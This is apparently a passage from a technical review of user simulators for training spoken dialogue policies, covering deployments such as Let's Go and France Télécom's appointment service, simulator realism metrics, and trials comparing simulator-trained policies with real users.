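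The challenge results are not enough to determine this, because the two systems also had different recognisers. One of the three systems, presumably the Cambridge one, ran in Europe, and its telephone connections were sometimes less reliable.

Testing on old recordings hadn't revealed the problem either. On calls from 2005 that Thomson and colleagues had kept out of training, their recogniser had a word error rate of 28.0%, compared with 42.5% in live use. Like a corpus used to fit a simulator, those recordings contained people's replies to a different system, in this case the older Carnegie Mellon one, which asked an open question first and narrower ones after that.

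### A large drop without a learned policy

The Cambridge entry was a POMDP system, but its policy was hand-written, and Thomson and colleagues left a learned one to future work. Its result therefore doesn't show the failure of a simulator-trained policy, although the same group had trained many policies on simulated callers. The hand-written rules were simple. For example, the system started again if it estimated a probability above 0.8 that the caller wanted to restart, and it asked callers to confirm values that it considered only moderately probable.

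The group had used simulated callers only for testing. The system succeeded in almost every simulated call when errors were rare, in 89% of calls by researchers, and in 65% of calls by the public. The drop shows that simulated and laboratory tests overestimated how well the system would do in service. It isn't evidence about whether learned policies exploit simulators, because the system had no learned policy.

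The simulation did correctly show performance getting worse as errors increased. But it couldn't predict how many errors there would be in Pittsburgh, and the designers had to supply that number as a setting.

### Wrong assumptions about where people travel

AT&T's system also had a hand-written policy, but it tracked probabilities for each slot statistically. Such tracking had made systems more robust in laboratory studies. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, Williams tested whether it helped with real callers by comparing the system's most probable value with the recogniser's latest top result.

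| Slot | Utterances | Recogniser's best guess correct | System's most likely value correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 1,520 | 50.6% | 52.6% |
| Location | 2,235 | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| Date | 173 | 71.7% | 80.3% |
| Time | 157 | 51.0% | 40.1% |

Tracking helped with two slots and hurt with the other two. Across all 4,085 utterances, the system's most likely value was correct on 52 fewer utterances than the recogniser's best guess. AT&T's lead in the live test therefore probably came more from its narrow questions than from more accurate slot values.

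Programming mistakes caused some of the damage, but a wrong assumption about callers also hurt the location slot. The designers set the starting probability of each place roughly in proportion to its number of bus stops. "Downtown" covered 17 stops and got a probability of 0.018, while the airport had one stop and got 0.00079, about 23 times less. But many callers wanted to go to the airport. Williams could have used records of earlier calls, but he wanted to see whether a system could do without them.

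Simulated callers whose destinations followed the same rule would not have exposed this mistake, because they would hardly ever have asked for the airport. AT&T fixed the problems it had found and deployed a second version in 2011. Williams called the results of the two deployments "quite mixed" in *Challenges and Opportunities for State Tracking in Statistical Spoken Dialog Systems*.

### Learned policies in public service

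The clearest case of a learned policy in public service is France Télécom's 1013+ service, which handled faulty telephone lines. If an automatic test confirmed a fault, the system tried to schedule a technician's visit. Putois and Laroche (2010) report in *Online Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that the appointment-scheduling part, which received about 8,000 calls a month, began learning from its customers in October 2009. They call it the first commercial spoken dialogue system to learn this way.

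The developers wrote several versions of some steps, and the system learned which worked best. It could propose an appointment or ask the customer to suggest one. It could refer to itself as "I", speak for the company as "we", or use impersonal sentences, and it could vary its wording and intonation. The reward was 30 for an appointment, 10 for a transfer to a human operator and 0 if the customer hung up, with 1 subtracted each time the system failed to hear or understand the customer. Customers had to confirm their appointments, so the system could detect success without relying on the kind of user ratings that had proved misleading for the Cambridge policy in 2011.

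The share of calls that ended with an appointment rose from 51%, when the system chose at random, to 70% after learning. Transfers to operators fell from about 36% to 20%, so most of the gain came from calls that an operator would otherwise have handled. The system learned to speak impersonally and to propose appointments itself. When it asked customers to suggest one, they hesitated or talked it over with someone in the room, and the speech recogniser did worse.

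The random-choice baseline is weak, as it was for NJFun, because a designer might have guessed that proposing a time works better. Jurčíček, Gašić and colleagues (2011), in *Online adaptation of dialogue systems*, say that learning also significantly improved on the hand-written set-up, but the completion rates that Putois and Laroche published compare learning only with random choice. Each of the company's servers learned separately, so new ones that joined on day 20 had to start from nothing. The average score dropped, but by the second month the new servers had reached the same solution as the old ones, which makes the result more convincing.

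The published account describes a system that learned from real customers and doesn't mention any training on simulated ones. The company had little need for a simulator because it received thousands of calls a month and the system had only a few choices to make. Customers could also tolerate random choices because developers had written every option.

That control mattered to companies. Putois and Laroche describe an industry principle that designers must specify a system's behaviour for every possible situation, and say that developers rejected fully learned policies as an "uncontrollable black box". Williams (2010), in a chapter on POMDP dialogue systems, gives the example of a bank's system, which must always check a caller's password before transferring money. The chapter recommends that a hand-written program list the permitted actions at each point and leave only the choice among them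 to learning. Even so, *From research to industry*, an article by France Télécom's successor, Orange, counts the appointment service among "very rare commercial success stories" for reinforcement learning in dialogue.

Among systems that served the public, an entry in the 2011 challenge is the most likely to have used a simulator-trained policy. In *POMDP-Based Let's Go System for Spoken Dialog Challenge*, Lee and Eskenazi (2012) used probability tracking and an optimised policy to choose what Let's Go said, and left the rest of the system unchanged. Their system performed about as well as an improved version of the existing service. They may well have trained the policy on simulated callers, since they presented a simulator for the same bus line that year in *An Unsupervised Approach to User Simulation* (Lee and Eskenazi, 2012), but this is an inference from the timing. Even if they did,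 the result would be hard to interpret because the tracking and the policy changed together, so a gain from one could have hidden a loss from the other.

None of these deployments is confirmed to have served the public with a policy trained on simulated callers, so direct evidence of how such policies perform with real callers is missing. Lee and Eskenazi, in *Incremental Sparse Bayesian Method for Online Dialog Strategy Learning*, wrote that policies trained on simulated users "always lag behind the optimal one for live users". This is nearly true by definition, because no policy can do better with live users than the best one for them. Neither their claim nor these deployments show how far behind such policies are in public service.

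## Which properties of a simulator predicted results with people

Developers have to choose a simulator before they can test the resulting policy with people, so it would help to know which properties of a simulator, measured in advance, lead to good policies. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen measures of realism, but very few have trained policies on different simulators and then tested them with people. Three studies did this between 2018 and 2023, and in each of them the policies differed less with people than in simulation.

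### Measuring realism

The simplest measures are precision and recall, which compare the simulator's reply to a recorded system turn with the real caller's reply:

Precision = 100 × acts that appear in both replies / acts in the simulated reply

Recall = 100 × acts that appear in both replies / acts in the real reply

If the caller gave a date and a time but the simulator gives only a date, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. The F-score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which is 67% here.

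Other measures use probabilities. Let p(i) be the share of real callers who give reply i, and q(i) the probability that the simulator gives it.

Perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ q(x)), summed over N recorded replies x

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ p(i) log₂(p(i)/q(i))

Entropy = −Σ q(i) log₂ q(i)

Perplexity is low when the simulator assigns high probabilities to the replies that real callers gave. The KL divergence is zero when the simulated and real proportions are identical, and grows as they differ more. Entropy measures only how varied the simulator's replies are, without comparing them with those of real callers.

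Williams (2007), in *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations*, argued that a simulator's job is to predict how well a system will perform with its real users. The paper therefore compares the scores of whole dialogues, using a normalised Cramér-von Mises divergence:

D = α √(Σ [F_real(x) − F_sim(x)]²), where α = √(12N/(4N² − 1))

The sum runs over the scores x of N real dialogues. F(x) is the share of dialogues that score less than x, plus half the share that score exactly x. The constant α keeps D between 0 and 1, where 0 means the scores match.

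An invented example shows how the measures behave. A system asks ten real callers where they want to go. Seven name a city, and their calls each score 16. Two ask for help, and their calls each score 12. One hangs up, and that call scores −5. Three simulators give the same three replies in different proportions, and each reply leads to the same score as it did with the real callers.

| Simulator | City / help / hang up | Expected precision | Perplexity | KL divergence | Entropy | Cramér-von Mises |
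|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches real callers | 70 / 20 / 10% | 54% | 2.2 | 0 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Always gives the commonest reply | 100 / 0 / 0% | 70% | infinite | infinite | 0 | 0.27 |
| Too varied | 40 / 30 / 30% | 37% | 2.7 | 0.29 | 1.57 | 0.30 |

Ranking simulators by precision puts the wrong one first, as it did with the deterministic callers in the 2010 Cambridge study. When every reply contains one act, expected precision is Σ p(i) q(i), where p(i) and q(i) are the proportions of act i among real and simulated replies. This is an average of the real proportions weighted by the simulated ones. Precision is therefore highest when the simulator always gives the most common real reply, and the same is true of recall.

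Perplexity and the KL divergence have the opposite weakness. Both become infinite if the simulator assigns zero probability to a reply that even one real caller gave, so researchers usually give unseen replies a small probability. Keizer and colleagues had to report the log-likelihood, which is closely related to perplexity, as minus infinity for the deterministic simulated callers.

Williams tried the divergence on a telephone dialler that connected staff at AT&T's research laboratory to colleagues they asked for by name. The study used two kinds of simulated caller, each with and without simulated recognition errors, and compared their scores with those of 148 real calls.

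| Simulated caller | No recognition errors | Recognition errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, always patient and cooperative | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Fitted to 320 recorded calls | 0.21 | 0.067 |

Adding recognition errors improved the hand-written caller about as much as fitting its behaviour to data did. The best simulator came closer to the test calls than the 320 recorded calls did (0.098). According to Williams, with 100 real calls, a difference of 0.09 is enough to rank two simulators correctly with 95% confidence. The scores of 0.20 and 0.21 are therefore too close to rank, but the best simulator's lead over both is reliable.

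However, the simulated callers in this test talked to the same system that had produced the recordings. The method needs real dialogues from the system under test, which a designer training a new policy doesn't have. Williams expected a simulator that predicts one system's performance to predict another's well, all else being equal, but did not test this.

### Why the measures disagree

In the Communicator flight-booking calls, the Pietquin simulator had slightly better precision and recall than the Levin simulator. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young also had each simulator hold 150 complete dialogues with a hand-written system. The Pietquin simulator matched how often and how quickly real callers completed their bookings less closely than the Levin simulator did, even though only the Pietquin simulator had a built-in goal. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young thought this goal was too rigid, because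 real callers change their plans and ask for things, such as rental-car insurance, that were not in the simulator's list of slots.

Simulated callers of both designs also completed their bookings more often than real callers, but took longer, possibly because they were too patient. The researchers warned that a single statistic is easy to match. A simulator that always hung up after the average number of turns in real calls would match their average length, even if its dialogues were nonsense.

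Georgila and colleagues found similar conflicts in 2006. Their longest n-grams had the best expected precision and recall, while the model based on a long list of facts had the best perplexity and was most likely to reproduce a caller's whole turn exactly. The "advanced" n-grams, which included flags for confirmed slots, had worse perplexity than ordinary n-grams of every length, but in complete dialogues with a learned policy, they filled and confirmed more slots with fewer system actions.

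Georgila and colleagues counted this last result in favour of the advanced n-grams. A high score means the simulated callers are easy to serve, which is realistic only if real callers are equally easy. The Cramér-von Mises divergence would penalise a simulator for scoring too high as well as too low.

People find it hard to judge how realistic a simulator is. Ai and Litman (2008), in *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, had 30 students judge 180 dialogues with a physics tutoring system, a quarter of them from real students and the rest from three simulators. Two judges rated each dialogue on a five-point scale from "definitely a computer" to "definitely a human", and gave the same rating only 23% of the time. When "cannot tell" answers are left out, the judges were right 55% of the time.

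| Source of the dialogue | Judged human | Cannot tell | Judged computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 48.9% | 28.9% | 22.2% |
| Simulator that tracked what each student knew | 43.3% | 31.1% | 25.6% |
| Simulator with realistic rates of correct answers | 41.1% | 26.7% | 32.2% |
| Random answers | 20.0% | 28.9% | 51.1% |

The averages followed the order Ai and Litman expected, but only the random simulator differed significantly from the others. Six automatic measures, such as the number of words per turn, explained just 8% to 17% of the variation in the judges' ratings. A second statistical model, which used the same measures to rank dialogues instead of rating them, put the four sources in the same order as the judges did. This is a modest success, since the top three were so close together.

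The judges' difficulty also contrasts with the results of Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, who could distinguish simulated from real flight-booking calls with simple statistics. A single simulated dialogue may look plausible even when the thousands of dialogues a policy trains on contain too few misunderstandings or too little variety overall.

Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, compared 13 measures and concluded that only five could predict a system's performance with users. The five included task completion, the Cramér-von Mises divergence and human judgement, but not precision, recall, perplexity or the KL divergence. They judged that only two measures assess the quality of a learned policy: testing the policy on people, and comparing it with recorded calls as the Cambridge group had done in 2005. They based these conclusions on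 how each measure works and did not check them in a trial.

### A neural simulator against an agenda-based one

*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), included a trial with real users. The simulator was a neural network trained on 1,609 calls to restaurant-search systems. In each turn it received a summary of the dialogue so far, including which of the caller's requests were still open and what the system had misunderstood. It then wrote a sentence one word at a time, randomly sampling each word, so the same situation could lead to different replies. The simulated caller had a goal and changed it if the system reported that no restaurant matched.

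The researchers trained five policies on this simulator and five on an agenda-based one, then tested all ten on both simulators. The table gives average success rates.

| Trained on | Training dialogues | Tested on neural simulator | Tested on agenda-based simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator | 1,000 | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Neural simulator | 4,000 | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Agenda-based simulator | 1,000 | 42.3% | 98.4% |
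| Agenda-based simulator | 4,000 | 45.5% | 99.5% |

The policies trained on the neural simulator did well on both simulators, while the others failed in more than half of their dialogues with the neural simulator. With longer training on the neural simulator, all five policies improved on it but got worse on the agenda-based one, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Kreyssig and colleagues suggested that the policies might be learning to exploit the neural simulator's shortcomings, but did not identify a particular behaviour.

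The trial with people used the policies that had done best on each simulator. Crowd workers held about 250 spoken dialogues with each policy and reported whether the policy had succeeded in each one.

| Trained on | Chosen for its result on | Success in that test | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator | Neural simulator | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| Neural simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 99.9% | 93.4% |
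| Agenda-based simulator | Neural simulator | 71.5% | 90.0% |
| Agenda-based simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 99.9% | 88.5% |

Kreyssig and colleagues concluded that the neural simulator was better, but reported no significance test. Pooling the two policies trained on each simulator gives 92.6% for the neural simulator and 89.3% for the agenda-based one. A difference this large, about 1.8 standard errors, would happen by chance about one time in 15. The result is suggestive, but the difference is much smaller than the gap of about 50 points when the researchers tested the policies on the neural simulator.

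For each training simulator, the policy that did better with people was the one chosen for its result on the other simulator. The differences were only 1.6 and 1.5 points, each well under one standard error, and if the policies were equally good, chance would produce the same pattern a quarter of the time. Kreyssig and colleagues nevertheless took it as further evidence of overfitting.

The trial also can't show which property of the neural simulator helped, if any did, because it tested them together. The simulator's behaviour came from data and was more varied, and it produced sentences, which a separate program had to turn back into dialogue acts before the policy could use them.

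### Six simulators for one restaurant service

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) varied these properties more systematically in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, using typed conversations about finding and booking a restaurant. Three of their simulators chose user acts from an agenda with hand-set rules, and three used a neural network trained on written dialogues. To produce sentences, some simulators filled in templates, some retrieved real sentences from the recorded dialogues, and some generated new ones. One of the neural simulators wrote sentences directly, without choosing an act first.

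The researchers trained a policy on each simulator and had 100 crowd workers try each resulting system. A worker's answer counted as 1 if the system had solved the problem, 0.5 if it had partly solved it and 0 if it hadn't. Separately, ten volunteers read simulated dialogues and rated the simulators out of 5. The table's fourth column leaves out each policy's own training simulator.

| Training simulator | Volunteers' rating | Success on training simulator | Average success on the other five | Solved, according to people |
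|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98% | 79% | 81% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 3.74 | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 3.36 | 98% | 87% | 90% |
| Neural, templates | 4.74 | 98% | 54% | 78% |
| Neural, retrieved sentences | 4.01 | 97% | 50% | 82% |
| Neural, sentences written directly | 2.64 | 80% | 40% | 61% |

The volunteers' favourite simulator produced the second-worst policy. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The rank correlation with the results with people was −0.09 for the volunteers' ratings, 0.14 for success on the training simulator, and 0.83 for average success on the other simulators. With only six policies, even 0.83 could be due to chance (p is about 0.06), but success on the other simulators was the most useful guide here.

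Shi and colleagues attributed the weakness of the neural simulators to how rarely they asked whether there was anything else, as real users sometimes did. The agenda-based simulator had an explicit rule for this request, but the neural simulators mostly followed the most common paths in the recorded dialogues. Policies trained on them therefore had little practice handling it. This explanation is more specific than most studies offer, but Shi and colleagues did not test it by adding the request to the neural simulators and retraining the policies.

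The held-out tests again exaggerated the differences. Policies trained on neural simulators succeeded in only 20% to 36% of dialogues with the agenda-based simulators, but they solved 61% to 82% of problems when tested with people.

### An agenda-based caller that could loop forever

If neural simulators follow the most common paths too closely, a different training method might make them more varied. Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023) tried adversarial training in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*. The usual method, maximum likelihood, adjusts a network to give high probabilities to the recorded replies. In adversarial training, a second network learns to distinguish real replies from simulated ones, and the simulator receives a reward when the second network classifies its reply as real. The simulator can be more varied because it doesn't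 have to reproduce the reply that a particular caller gave.

Most of the adversarial simulators started with some maximum-likelihood training, measured in epochs, or passes through the data. The researchers trained five policies on each simulator and tested them on all the neural simulators and an agenda-based one. They then chose three of the training simulators and tested all five policies from each with people. In the table, success with people is the share of crowd workers who said they got all the information they wanted, with standard errors.

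| Training simulator | F-score | KL divergence | Entropy | Success on neural simulators | Success on agenda-based simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 49.5 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 76.4% | 72.7% | 86.6 ± 2.4% |
| Adversarial after 1 epoch | 34.0 | 0.89 | 2.21 | 77.2% | 88.7% | 88.2 ± 2.3% |
| Adversarial after 30 epochs | 48.5 | 0.52 | 1.87 | 75.7% | 52.9% | – |
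| Agenda-based | – | – | – | 75.1% | 96.7% | 88.5 ± 2.3% |

Policies trained on the agenda-based simulator led the maximum-likelihood policies by 24 points on that simulator, but by 1.9 points with people (standard error of the difference 3.3). The adversarial policies' lead over the maximum-likelihood policies shrank from 16 points to 1.6, or half a standard error. With about 200 dialogues per group, the trial can't rule out a real difference of up to about eight points, but it does rule out one near 24.

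Workers rated the adversarial policies somewhat higher for understanding what they said (4.93 out of 6, compared with 4.61). The difference is 2.2 standard errors, but it was the largest difference among six questions, so it is weak evidence of an advantage.

Part of the 24-point gap comes from a peculiarity of the agenda-based simulator. Keizer and colleagues explain that it makes few random choices and can get stuck in an infinite loop. If the system repeats a question and the simulated caller repeats the same unhelpful answer, nothing changes and the dialogue fails. Training on this simulator therefore favors policies that avoid such loops. Training on more varied simulated callers does so less, because those callers eventually say something different. People do too, so the ability to avoid loops helps a policy much less in a trial with people than on this simulator.

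Keizer and colleagues also found that more maximum-likelihood training before the adversarial stage led to worse policies, especially on the agenda-based simulator. They suggested that these policies had experienced too little variety, because simulators with more of this training had lower entropy. This explanation fits the adversarial simulators but not the maximum-likelihood simulator, which had lower entropy than the adversarial one after 30 epochs but produced policies that did 20 points better on the agenda-based simulator. The researchers did not test policies trained on the low-entropy adversarial simulators with people, so the drop from 88.7% to 52.9% may also be mostly due to loops.

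### Evidence for each property

A close fit to recorded replies did not predict success with people. In the 2023 trial, the maximum-likelihood simulator's F-score was 15 points higher than the adversarial one's, but the policies trained on it did no better with people. Simulators learned from data also had no consistent advantage over those with hand-written rules. Policies trained on the neural simulator did slightly better in 2018, those trained on agenda-based simulators did better in 2019, and there was no clear difference in 2023. The physics tutoring experiments also suggest that training doesn't always require a realistic simulator. For testing a system, however, Ai found that a statistical simulator could give results similar to those from people.

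The evidence for variety is stronger, but it depends on the kind of variety. The missing request in Shi and colleagues' neural simulators suggests that a simulator should produce all the acts that people produce, including uncommon ones. The simulated results with deterministic callers and restricted random students also support this. There is less evidence that varied wording helps. Among the agenda-based simulators, the policy trained with retrieved sentences did 9 points (about 2.3 standard errors) better with people than the one trained with templates. But the policy trained with generated sentences did just as well as the one trained with retrieved sentences, even though its simulator used the smallest vocabulary of all six.

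The effect of goal consistency is harder to judge because nearly all the simulators in these trials had it. The simulator that volunteers rated worst at sticking to its goal also produced the policy that did worst with people. But it was also rated lowest for coherence and tied for lowest for fluency, so any of these could be responsible. The other five were all rated high for goal consistency, and differences in those ratings did not predict which policy people would prefer. A simulated caller probably needs a reasonably stable goal for training to work at all, since otherwise there is no way to tell whether a dialogue succeeded.

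The dialler experiment showed that simulating realistic recognition errors improves predictions of a system's scores. Whether it also leads to better policies remains largely untested with people. None of the three trials changed only the error model, and Shi and colleagues' crowd workers typed, so there was no speech recognition.

Held-out simulator scores have the best record of the five. They put the policies in roughly the right order in 2019 and correctly predicted the direction of the small differences with people in 2018 and 2023, but they greatly exaggerated the size of the differences. The choice of test simulator also matters. On Shi and colleagues' neural simulator with retrieved sentences, the policy trained on neural templates scored slightly higher than the one trained on an agenda with generated sentences (97.5% and 96.5%), but with people it did 12 points worse. Averaging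 over several simulators is safer, although they may all share a flaw, as they did in the 2005 experiment.

### Language models as simulated users

Researchers now often train AI assistants with large language models playing the user, but simulated users still differ greatly from real ones. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, but in 82% to 84% when leading language models played the user. These models have learned to be helpful and explicit, which makes them easier to serve than real customers. Two smaller models made the tasks too hard, lowering success to about 48%, while simulators trained for the role came within about 10 points of the real figure. Phan and colleagues then trained agents on either GPT-5.5 or their own simulator, which had learned from human conversations and practised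 awkward behaviour such as changing requirements halfway through. Agents trained on their simulator did better with all nine simulated users that neither group had trained on, scoring 29.5 on average compared with 26.1. This supports training on realistic variety, but the comparison used only simulated users, and such differences shrank with people in the three older studies.

Agents can also do better with the simulator they were trained on. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes two agents, one trained with a smaller language model as the user and one with a larger model from the same family. Partway through training, each agent did better than the other with its own training user, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. The researchers ran each training only once and did not regard this as a stable advantage for either simulator.

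Tests on people are still uncommon, but less so than they used to be. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compared assistants that differed only in their training simulator, in tests that included 283 human participants, according to Phan and colleagues. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), says that human tests confirmed the gains of UserRL, a system for training agents on simulated users. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant's question-asking strategy partly carried over from simulated users to people, but people answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions. The simulator's simple rule for impatience did not predict this drop. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, but continue if something important is still missing.
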